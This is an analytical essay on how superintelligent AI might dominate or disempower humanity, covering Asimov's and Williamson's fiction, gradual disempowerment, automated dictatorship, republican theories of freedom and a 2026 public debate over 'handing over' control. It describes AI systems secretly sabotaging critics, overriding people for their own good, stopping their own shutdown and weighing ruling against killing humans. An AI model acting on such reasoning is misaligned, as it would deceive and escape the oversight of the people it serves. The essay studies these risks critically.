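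Steckler accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one of these obstacles, but thinks it unlikely to overcome all of them. This is a good reason to doubt that it could suddenly seize the armed forces, but it applies less well to the plot of *Colossus*, in which the president hands over the missiles himself. Steckler thinks the US military is unlikely to give up control on that scale, and slow procurement would leave time to reconsider. But future governments could reverse the decisions that provide this protection.

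### The Machines that made small mistakes

In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, four huge computers called the Machines each manage the economy of one region of the world. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, is worried about minor failures. A steel company has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain is producing too little. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a movement opposed to the Machines, of ignoring their instructions in order to discredit them, and he wants to suppress it.

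Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that the errors are deliberate. The Machines are forbidden to let humanity come to harm, and they have worked out that humanity would suffer without them. So they cause their opponents small setbacks, such as losing an important post. The Machines keep this secret because people would resent it.

To rule without weapons, these rulers need to control the calculations that factories use to decide what to make, and people need to be used to following the results. Managers are free to ignore the Machines' advice, but those who do usually do worse than their competitors. The Machines can even make use of disobedience. If a mine director always produces 10% less than they recommend, they can recommend 11% more than they want.

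This is hidden rule without simulation, since the canal and the lost jobs are real. Unlike the old man whose nephew kept him indoors, Asimov's characters are wrong mainly about who makes the decisions and why. They don't know that they are subject to an unchecked will. A machine could keep up a deception like this with little effort, because it has to hide only its reasons.

People could still detect the scheme, since a pattern of punishment leaves traces. If one manager in 20 belonged to the Society and the errors fell at random, the chance that five errors would all hit members is one in 3.2 million. Byerley notices that the trouble gathers around the Society, but he draws the wrong conclusion. An investigator would need a list of the Machines' critics, along with economic records that the Machines hadn't prepared. The scheme also depends on the four Machines working together, because a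 rival system could expose the false figures.

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future to the Machines that run the world economy. Calvin replies that it never had one, because economic forces and the weather always decided what people could do. But unlike the weather, the Machines single out people who oppose them.

### Losing control without a plot

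Asimov's Machines have a plan, but in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control even if no machine or person intended it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present partly because these systems need people to run. Voting and shopping give people some deliberate control, but the need for human work and cooperation may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

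In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. So businesses mostly make what people want, and people can pay for it because they work. Suppose AI does a job better and more cheaply. A company that keeps human staff, or insists that a human check every decision, loses business to one that doesn't. Labour law and payroll taxes make people still more expensive by comparison. Students stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which leaves employers with even less choice. In the milder version of this future, people live well on investments or state payments but gradually lose influence over what the economy produces. In the harsher version, machines outbid them for land and energy.

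Culture changes in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea can persist even if its human followers do not survive. Kulveit and his colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. The harm was small, and the example shows only that a pattern can persist because machines reproduce it easily.

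States need people to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and run the courts. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their people, so they can buy the loyalty of soldiers and elites and give less attention to everyone else. Tax revenue from AI companies could have the same effect. Automated police could predict and prevent protests, and if AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, people might be unable to use it without AI help.

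Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct the others could move the problem from one system to another. If voters made the government tax AI companies and share out the money, for instance, citizens would depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes. Companies enriched by AI could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising against the tax.

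On this route no ruler has to make people obey, because each step benefits whoever takes it. Butler described something similar, but his machines needed people. Kulveit and his colleagues compare people at the end of the process to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they can't understand or influence. Farmers keep cattle because they are useful, but the comparison doesn't give the systems a similar reason to keep people. Kulveit and his colleagues add that the process could plausibly end in human extinction.

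### Whether people would stand for it

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. Its feedback loops all make things worse while people look on. He points out that disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised revolt. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines from 1830, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. The same technology could also have different results in different countries because their institutions differ. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons for keeping control.

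This is a strong objection to the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent, but it shows less about whether resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Screenwriters could put pressure on studios by striking because studios needed scripts, but workers whom nobody needs would not have that leverage. People would therefore have to act while institutions still depended on them, which may be before most of them feel any harm.

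International competition also limits what one country can do. A government that keeps people in charge of its army and economy may fall behind one that doesn't, and Kulveit and his colleagues expect this to push governments towards automation. But countries can accept some disadvantage for things they value, and they can make agreements with one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably says that anyone who argues that concentrated power will lead to permanent disempowerment must explain why attempts to correct the problem fail. Kulveit and his colleagues explain how these attempts could fail, but they don't show that the failures would come faster than the attempts.

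### Happy slaves

In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp expects people to lose their freedom even if AI acts entirely in their interests. Krook imagines machines that make better decisions than people about everything from dinner to marriage. A person could then keep making their own decisions and live worse, or do what the machine advises and become "something of a slave".

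Krook uses driving as an example of how this might start. He cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Some people already ask whether humans have a duty to stop driving. Krook then imagines a much cleverer car whose purpose is to prevent harm. It might refuse to take you to your best friend's birthday party on a rainy Sunday night. If machines made every important decision on the same principle, humanity would be in the position of someone under a conservatorship, as the singer Britney Spears was for 13 years. In a conservatorship, a court gives a guardian control of a person's money and life.

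People keep obeying on this route because they lose the ability to do without the machine. Krook cites research in which students who handed their work to ChatGPT procrastinated more, remembered less and got lower marks. Someone who has never managed his own money has a good reason to let the machine keep managing it, and that reason gets stronger the longer the machine does so.

Krook expects some to reply that people would be happy under machine rule, and compares this to slave owners' claims. George Fitzhugh, who defended American slavery, wrote in 1857 that Southern slaves were the happiest people in the world. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, explained that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook concludes that nobody deprived of freedom can be truly happy, and that no reward can make up for losing it.

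The history shows how easily masters deceive themselves, but it doesn't show that following good advice is slavery. Slaves who left risked capture and a whipping, whereas a driver can ignore her satnav and take the coast road. The comparison is closer if she can't get insurance without the satnav, or no longer knows how to read a map, or the car won't turn. So this route should be judged by whether people can take back a decision they have handed over, and what they would lose by doing so. They could deliberately preserve that ability, as airline pilots do when they practise flying by hand. Krook's argument doesn't establish that people would fail to do this, though his examples of everyday convenience suggest many wouldn't bother.

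### A dictator without henchmen

Tyrants have always needed soldiers and officials, who can limit what a ruler does by refusing orders, delaying them or warning his victims. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. A government also has to avoid doing too much harm to the families its soldiers come from.

A coup normally needs thousands of people to cooperate or at least stand aside. Machines could remove this check even if they had no goals of their own. If robots did the soldiers' work, a coup might need only the person who could change their instructions. That person could be a president with legal authority over the robots, or an engineer who had secretly designed their software to obey him before the army bought it.

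*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises an article by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier on why AI appeals to autocrats. A general who is able enough to win a war can also stage a coup, so dictators often appoint loyal but incompetent people, who run the state badly. AI offers dictators two ways to avoid this problem. They can watch their subordinates more closely, as China did with a system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Or they can replace their subordinates. The head of the Russian state broadcaster RT has said that some of its newsreaders don't exist, need no salary and won't get arrested.

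Both methods have problems. Officials watched by Zero Trust put pressure on the government, and local authorities began to roll the system back from 2019. Replacing officials with machines makes a ruler depend on the engineers who maintain them. Gunitsky calls these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who came to choose emperors. The engineers could delay an alert by a few hours or change which threats the ruler sees, and he wouldn't know enough to catch them. When Russian computer specialists began leaving the country in 2022, the Kremlin tried to keep them by exempting them from conscription and subsidising their mortgages. Most autocracies would also have to rent the best systems from foreign companies, whose governments could cut off access.

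*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. It reasons that a regime can frighten an official with prison but can't threaten a machine that has no feelings, so "machine loyalty" isn't loyalty at all. The point about threats is plausible, but a machine without feelings wouldn't pity protesters either, and if training had made it reliably obedient, the regime wouldn't need to threaten it.

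Making machines obedient would reduce the danger of a takeover by AI, but it would also help a tyrant. To stage a coup with AI, he would have to give it weapons and remove the people who could stop it. If its obedience was unreliable, it could then use those advantages for itself.

Human tyranny also requires much less technology than the other routes. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and identifies features that help authoritarian rule, including pooling large amounts of data, merging civilian with military systems, and weak oversight. These features appear in democracies as well as dictatorships, and they don't require advanced or even very accurate AI. For example, a face-recognition system that often misidentifies people can still keep them away from a demonstration.

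A dictator also has motives that a machine may lack. He may want admirers, taxes or revenge, all of which require living people. The word "enslavement" therefore fits this route better than it fits most stories about machines, although the masters would be human. Engineers, rivals and foreign suppliers could still bring him down, but they would have less chance once machines could maintain themselves.

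### Power to act and power over people

Most of these routes rest on the assumption that if AI becomes powerful, people become weaker. The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024) that this doesn't necessarily follow, because "power" has two meanings. Power-to is the ability to do things. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer gains money and influence, and her patients also gain, because healthy people can do more. Power-to can therefore grow on both sides at once, whereas illegitimate power over someone always leaves that person with less power.

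Instrumental convergence gives machines a reason to seek power in the sense of the ability to achieve their goals. Anyone who concludes from this alone that people will lose power is confusing that ability with power over people. To complete the argument, they have to show either that machines would also seek power over people, or that machines would gather resources in a way that left people without enough.

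Bales distinguishes three harms that people might then suffer: domination, in which AI has illegitimate power over them; incapacitation, in which they can no longer build decent lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. If humans kept the Earth while machines settled the rest of the galaxy, daily life might go on happily, but humanity would have no say in most of what happened.

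How much people lost would depend largely on how broad the machines' goals were. A system whose task is to advise on one share trade in the next minute gains little by controlling a country, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means, could treat even slight human interference as an obstacle. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop goals that broad.

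Ruling people also makes sense for a machine only within a limited range of ability, which Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". The machine must be strong enough to control people, but not so strong that it gains nothing from their work and has nothing to fear from them. If machines improve gradually, they may pass through the zone and might rule people for a few years before losing interest. But the zone may not exist, because any machine able to rule people might already be able to do without them.

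A machine would gain by enslaving people only if force worked better than trade. Countries often trade instead of fighting because war is expensive and they might lose. A machine that attacked people would risk retaliation, and people would have AI systems of their own to help them. If there were several powerful machines, people might ally with some of them against the others.

Powerful AI would not necessarily leave people powerless, and how much more it would take depends on what we count as a loss of power. An alliance protects the weaker partner only while the stronger one gains something from it. Even if each machine's goals are limited, their combined effect may not be. Bales compares many modest systems, each taking a little, to a plague of locusts, and the account by Kulveit and his colleagues depends on this kind of accumulation. Machines might also have power over people and never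 use it. Bales accepts that if highly capable AI controlled armies and economies, people would plausibly be dominated even if it left them alone, like a tenant whose landlord could evict him but never does. Human subjection therefore requires fairly few assumptions beyond powerful AI, while forced labour or misery requires several more. Bales finds the existing arguments for those further assumptions speculative and is sceptical of a takeover.

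### What it would cost to rule

A machine that saw people as a problem could rule them, kill them or keep out of their way. Ruling them would use resources for as long as it lasted. If watching each person continuously took one 700-watt Nvidia H100 chip, watching eight billion people would take 5.6 trillion watts, about 1.6 times the electricity the world now generates. If one chip could watch 100 people, watching everyone would take about 1.6% of the world's electricity. Ruling by threat, as Colossus does, would take even less, because the machine would need to watch only the people who could disarm it.

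Killing everyone would take effort once, while ruling them would take effort for as long as it lasted. But an attempt to kill everyone might fail and provoke retaliation, and until the machine had robots to run the power stations, it would be destroying its own workforce. Suppose that, counting these risks, the machine expects to lose as much by killing people as by ruling them for 50 years. It would then do better to rule if it expected to need control for 20 years, but to kill if it was planning for 1,000 years, unless people's work made up for the resources spent controlling them.

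Leaving people alone could take less effort than ruling them for a machine that could collect sunlight elsewhere in the solar system, because the Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's output. The machine would first have to get its factories into space, and it would risk people later building a rival. Bales suggests that if people had sufficiently destructive weapons, the machine might be better off leaving them alone, because it would lose more by attacking them than it would gain from the Earth.

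For a machine with no interest in people, ruling is the best choice only while they are dangerous or useful and killing them is too risky. Other machines have goals that require living people. Colossus and Asimov's Machines keep humanity alive because their makers built them to protect it, which they could not do by killing everyone or by leaving people free to start another war.

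## Whether rule by a kind machine would be slavery

The best-known remark about living under superior machines is a joke published in *Life* magazine in November 1970. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about the wheeled robot Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes Marvin Minsky on what would happen once computers got control. People would survive "at their sufferance", Minsky says, and "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

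In context, the remark is a warning. Minsky had just explained that nobody could unplug such machines, because switching off a system that ran a country's economy would be like cutting off its food supply. He and his colleague Seymour Papert wanted the problem of control solved before computers took charge of anything a society needs to survive.

The article is not very reliable. It misspells the robot's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and has Minsky predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Pamela McCorduck records in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, that Minsky later complained the article had misquoted him. Historians usually connect his complaint with the prediction, and it is unclear whether he also disowned the line about pets. That line also became gloomier and gained a deadline in retelling. In American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial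 Intelligence*, Minsky says that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets".

Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, liked the idea. In 2015 he said that people would want to be "the family pet", with someone always looking after them.

The philosopher Morgan Luck explains why it matters who is right. People board planes even though a crash would kill them, because they expect to land safely. But if the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived after a few terrifying days, they would stay home without needing to know the odds of a crash. Minsky described being kept as a pet as the lucky outcome. Luck argues that if that outcome is bad, people can reject superintelligence without calculating anything, but if it is good, they still have to ask how likely it is.

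### The horse with a loose rein

The case against becoming pets draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who asks us to imagine a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes. Pettit says the horse isn't free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment. The horse would be free on another common view, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, that people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want.

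In Pettit's terms the rider dominates the horse, as a landlord dominates a tenant without a lease. One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it is able to interfere with what the other does,
2. its interference would be arbitrary, and
3. this is true of at least some of the choices open to the other.

Interference is "arbitrary" in this sense if the person subject to it has no control over it, whether or not it is random or spiteful. A tax office takes people's money, but taxpayers can appeal against a bill and vote for a government that will change the law. If those checks work, the tax office interferes without dominating anyone. An aunt who pays a student's fees, and could stop if he switched from law to music, dominates him in that choice even if she loves music and would keep paying.

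The third condition means domination can be partial. A restaurant owner may dominate a waiter in choices about the waiter's shifts but not his religion. Pettit also treats domination as a matter of degree, so condemning the aunt under such a theory does not require equating her with a slave owner.

He offers a rough check called the eyeball test. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, even if one is much richer. The student with the generous aunt may find himself laughing at her jokes. A supporter of negative liberty would find no interference here, but the student is already adjusting his behaviour to keep her happy.

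The idea is much older than Pettit. Algernon Sidney, an English republican beheaded in 1683, wrote with kings in mind that a man who serves the gentlest master in the world is still a slave.

Critics object that almost anyone could interfere with almost anyone else. Your neighbours could band together and lock you in your cellar, and if that possibility were enough to make you unfree, nobody would ever be free. The philosopher Thomas Simpson pressed this point in "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017). It is a real difficulty for a theory of life among equals, but less of one for the case of a superintelligence strong enough to defeat every government, because such a machine would not have to agree on a plan with others or worry about the police, as your neighbours would.

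### Sparrow's case against friendly machines

In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied Pettit's theory to a friendly superintelligence, meaning one that is well disposed towards people. Many researchers regard building such a machine as success. Sparrow thinks we would be its slaves. Luck sets out the argument in steps:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody can be free while something dominates them.
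3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate everyone.
4. So people should not want one to exist.

Sparrow defends the third step by pointing out that a friendly superintelligence could still interfere in our choices whenever it liked, and we would have no control over whether it did.

One reply is that a friendly machine would interfere only for our own good. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Pettit similarly says that a paternalist who overrides you for your own good has replaced your view of your interests with his own.

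Another reply is that the machine could ask people what they want and do it. Sparrow agrees that this would be better, but he thinks a government is compatible with freedom only if it consults its citizens and they can remove it when its reasons don't persuade them. Nobody could remove a superintelligence, so it would listen to us only because it chose to.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. A supporter of negative liberty will reject the second, because an unused power does not stop anyone from acting. But even she has reason to worry about how long the machine will stay kind. Suppose the chance that it ceases to be kind is one in a thousand each year. It then has about a 90% chance of staying kind for a century, but only a 37% chance of doing so for a thousand years. The yearly figure is invented, but any constant yearly risk, however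 small, becomes large over enough time if people can never take the power back.

Whether "slaves" is the right word depends on what enslavement means. Humans kept as pampered pets would do no forced labour, and a machine that ruled openly would not be deceiving them. But they would be subject to another's unchecked will, which is what Sidney meant by slavery. Most people today associate the word with auctions, whips and children sold away from their parents, so it will suggest to them a cruelty that Sparrow's argument does not predict.

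### Kindness with nothing left to do

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about machines that never mean any harm. Humanoid robots arrive in a town with a directive to serve and obey people and to guard them from harm. Customers sign over their property in return for the service. The humanoids then take over every activity in which someone might get hurt, including driving and working with tools. They fit the houses with doors that people can't open for themselves, and they perform brain surgery on anyone who stays unhappy.

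Sledge, the inventor of the humanoids, tries to destroy the machinery that controls them. The humanoids stop him and operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful. Underhill hastily assures them that he is happy too. At the end of the story, he sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

People living this way are unfree under nearly every theory of freedom. The humanoids interfere all day long and nobody can make them stop, so we can't tell from the story whether the interference or the unchecked power is the problem. To find out, we have to change one and keep the other fixed.

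In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes several possible futures, including three in which a machine has nearly unlimited power. His "protector god" looks after human happiness but intervenes so discreetly that people feel in control of their lives, and many doubt that it exists. His "benevolent dictator" governs openly and enforces strict rules, and most people are content with it. His "zookeeper" keeps some humans alive, who feel like caged animals and lament their fate.

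All three machines dominate people by Pettit's definition. But almost anyone would rather live under the protector god than in the zoo, so domination can't be the only thing that matters. Sparrow can accept this, since he claims only that people would be unfree in each case, not that they would be equally miserable.

One fault of the protector god is that people can't object to its decisions, because they don't know that anyone made them. The dictator's subjects at least know whom to complain to, although complaining may do them no good. If the protector god made a woman's job application fail because it thought the job would make her unhappy, she would blame the interviewer or herself. Asimov's Machines also keep their rule secret.

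The same interference can also come from different kinds of power. In many countries, a gambler can put himself on a list of people whom casinos must turn away. A benevolent dictator that disapproved of gambling would have him turned away too. But he chose to join the list and can usually leave it after a set period, whereas the dictator's ban would last until the dictator changed its mind. Most people would find the ban more objectionable, even if it did him just as much good.

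So both the interference and the power matter. Humans kept as family pets, as Wozniak imagines, may be comfortable. Drawing on theology, Luck thinks a comfortable life under a good enough master might be worth some loss of freedom.

### Putting God in the machine's place

Luck replaces "a friendly superintelligence" with "God" in Sparrow's argument. God could interfere in our choices at any time, and we have no control over whether he does. His goodness doesn't make us free, since Sparrow says that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Nor would we be free if God consulted us first, because we couldn't overthrow him. We would also fail the eyeball test. By this argument, we should not want God to exist.

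Many people want God to exist, including some who don't believe he exists. Luck argues that they must either change their minds or reject one of Sparrow's premises. He suggests rejecting the first, that we should want to be free, at least if being free means being as free as possible.

To support this, Luck describes two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps humanity develop technologies that gradually corrupt it. People become so attached to their endless luxury that they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten it. In the first future, the machine can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the machine stops the attack. Only the second machine dominates us, but he thinks the second future is clearly better.

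He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when it is right to. He compares this to childhood. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents can't raise children well, and with the intimacy they need, without some power over them that nobody fully checks. She thinks parents should dominate their children as little as they can, but she doesn't think they should stop entirely.

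The comparison with God is sound on the narrow question of whether a good master dominates. If perfect goodness doesn't prevent domination, a machine's friendliness won't either. But some people will accept the conclusion about God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hopes there is no God. Luck's argument gives Nagel no reason to reject any of Sparrow's premises.

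The comparison with God is weaker on whether domination would be bad. In the philosophical conception that Luck uses, God's goodness follows from his knowledge and freedom, so nobody has to test it. A machine would be good only if its engineers had succeeded, and they could be wrong about that. Wanting God to exist also imposes nothing on anyone else, while a company that builds a superintelligence creates a master for eight billion people without asking most of them.

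In Luck's example of the alien war, humanity as a whole wants the war, so any check that people controlled would fail, and only a power beyond their control could save the aliens. A republican therefore can't simply reply that police also stop people from attacking others, and do so without dominating anyone because they answer to courts and voters. If we agree that the machine should step in, we accept that uncontrolled power is sometimes better than none. But this doesn't commit us to accepting it as a permanent arrangement for beings who are not about to attack anyone.

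Parents are a poor model for permanent rule. Children grow up and leave, and in the meantime teachers, relatives and courts can step in if a parent is cruel. Luck concedes that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master. He concludes that losing some freedom to the right kind of master would not be what made the outcome bad, but leaves open whether anyone could build such a master.

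### A machine that cannot want to harm us

Sparrow doubts that engineers could build a superintelligence that was incapable of wanting to harm people. He also wonders whether a machine with such limits on its desires would count as an agent, and so as truly intelligent.

Luck has a good answer to the second doubt. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. God, as philosophers usually describe him, can't have immoral desires, and few believers think this makes him less of an agent. A machine that couldn't want to harm us could presumably be an agent too.

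But a machine that can't want to harm people might still dominate them by overruling them. Williamson's humanoids already fit this description, since they never depart from their directive to guard people from harm. They decide what counts as harm, however, and they consider a man with a chisel to be in danger. If nobody can change a machine's idea of harm once it is running, a small mistake in that idea could last forever.

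A more promising design would be a machine that couldn't want to overrule people when they decided to correct it or switch it off. Its makers might still misjudge what is good for people, but people could then fix the mistake. By Pettit's definition, they would have some control over the machine's power.

A sceptic could reply that this control is an illusion, because the machine would obey only as long as its design made it willing. Human governments also depend on willingness, but a prime minister who tried to stay in office after losing an election would need help from thousands of officials and soldiers, any of whom might refuse. The machine's obedience would depend on one design, and if that design had a flaw, millions of copies might share it. Several independently built systems, with people still running the power stations and the courts, would give a firmer guarantee than a single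 well-meaning machine.

Obedience also raises the problem of Luck's aliens. A machine that always accepts correction would have to stand aside if humanity ordered it not to interfere with the war. If it could refuse, it would have power that people don't control. Designers can't fully avoid both dangers. Sparrow worries most about the uncontrolled power, while Luck worries most about a machine that has to stand aside.

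### The argument of November 2026

Philosophers debated this question in relative obscurity until AI companies began arguing about it in public. In late November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She cited unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. The reasoning she describes resembles the case for self-driving cars: once a machine can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational, or even unethical.

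Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend. In a 2024 essay he suggested, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Mills that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

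Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk was less troubled by the prospect, or at least more resigned to it. Mills reports that he again predicted people would become "like pet Labradors".

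Amodei replied the day the Axios report appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro reports that he compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, saying that a central authority might decide faster but that speed would not justify giving up self-determination. He accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for praising human control while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Axios stood by its report.

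Amodei mainly argued that the report had blurred the distinction between an AI that governs society and an AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Pettit's theory supports the distinction. A company that lets a machine design a drug can test the result, reject it and give the next project to a chemist, so the machine has no uncontrolled power over anyone.

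Some of the remarks Mills quotes are harder to read as giving machines tasks without letting them govern. Deciding how much each person receives is a large part of what governments do, so a machine that did this would be governing even if someone called it a task. Kulveit and his colleagues also fear that machines could take on so many tasks that they end up running society without anyone having voted for it. The distinction between doing tasks and governing is useful only while people can still take the tasks back.

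Despite the quarrel, Amodei, Altman and Wang all say publicly that people should not hand society over to AI. Critics doubt that they have a way to prevent a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, writes that most AI companies know a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better solution. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence. Sparrow's argument suggests the same conclusion.

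### Whether consent changes the verdict

If people freely chose to hand power to a kind machine, it might seem wrong to call them its slaves. The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo doubts that most people will get to choose. In her essay *Handing over humanity* (2026), someone who builds AI at a big lab tells her that he expects an AI to rule humanity permanently. He would prefer a different outcome, but he finds this one much better than everybody dying, which is what he fears most.

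Teslo found this view common in San Francisco, even among people who want humanity to survive, though she had been there for only three weeks and was giving her impressions rather than survey results. She cites an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that. She also finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports her estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, and says that the public strongly opposes one.

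The attitude of the man from the AI lab is closer to resignation than to consent. Someone who gives up control because he thinks he will lose it anyway has not agreed to lose it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made this point in a lecture at Harvard in October. He said that people in the industry expect machines to take charge because they share an intuition that it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good.

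Even if 90% of the world voted for the handover in a fair referendum, 800 million of its eight billion people would live under a ruler they had rejected. Losing voters normally accept a result partly because they can try again in a few years, but a permanent handover would have no next election. Within about a century, almost everyone alive would have been born after the vote. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports Teslo's similar argument that a permanent transfer could prevent later generations from making their own choices.

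Even unanimous consent might not be enough. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person should not be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all later use of it. Underhill's neighbours signed their property away willingly, but they still could not open a door when they wanted to.

Consent matters much more if people can withdraw it. A handover could lapse after ten years unless people voted to renew it, much as the gambler's name comes off the casino's list. People would then control the machine's power, and Pettit's objection would be much weaker. But this would work only if the machine stepped down when its term ended and people could manage without it.

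The Roman republic had such an arrangement. In an emergency it appointed a dictator, traditionally for no more than six months, and for centuries the dictators gave up their power on time. Then in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. A group of senators stabbed him to death within weeks, but his death did not restore the republic. People would probably be unable to remove a superintelligence by force.

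## How people could be held in a simulation

In Williamson's story, Underhill at least knew the humanoids were in charge. People held in a simulation would not know they had a ruler, so they could neither consent to its rule nor object to it.

People could be held in simulated surroundings or as simulated minds. In simulated surroundings, a machine feeds a false world to the senses of people who still have biological brains. Their bodies still need food and air, and in principle they could wake up. Simulated minds are people who exist as software inside a computed world. They have no outside body to wake up in, and whoever controls the computer can pause them, copy them or change their memories.

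To put living people in a simulated world, a machine would have to capture them and connect their nerves to a computer. To simulate minds as well, it would have to copy human brains or design new minds like them. Either way, it would also have to compute a convincing world and deal with any errors the inhabitants might notice.

### From *Simulacron-3* to *The Matrix*

In 1641, Descartes imagined that an evil demon might be deceiving him about the whole external world. Later writers replaced the demon with a computer and added a motive for the deception.

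In Daniel F. Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), a company builds a computer model of a city full of people to study public opinion without pollsters. The people in the model are conscious and think their city is real. Douglas Hall, who works on the project, finds that a colleague has vanished and that nobody else remembers him. On a drive out of town, he sees the road ahead end in blackness. He eventually learns that his own world is also a model, and that people in a world above his built it for the same kind of research.

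In his essay "Pigs in Cyberspace" (1992), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that superintelligent minds would spread through space, turning matter into computers as they went. If they devoted even a tiny part of their thought to the human past, they would replay our whole history many times. He concluded that the present moment is almost certainly part of one of these replays, and that since we can't find out, "we can only wallow in the scenery". The minds would simulate people in the course of thinking about history, without intending to imprison them.

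In *The Matrix* (1999), machines that have won a war against humanity keep people in pods and feed their brains a simulation of the late twentieth century. This keeps the people still while the machines harvest their body heat, although keeping them alive would use more energy than the heat provides. Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation, says the machines first tried a world without suffering, but people would not accept it and "entire crops were lost". The film comes closest to the fear because its machines defeat living people and then deceive them to keep them captive. In Galouye's and Moravec's versions, the simulated people never lived anywhere else.

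### Wiring up a living brain

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that a person's senses together deliver at most about 10⁸ bits (100 megabits) a second. An ordinary home internet connection can carry that much data, but getting it into the nerves is much harder.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes Neuralink's N1, one of the most advanced brain implants. It has 1,024 electrodes and has let paralysed people move a computer cursor at up to 8 bits a second. In one patient, some of the threads that carry the electrodes pulled back after surgery. A captor would need to send signals into the brain through the optic nerves, each of which has about a million fibres, but the N1 mainly reads signals coming out.

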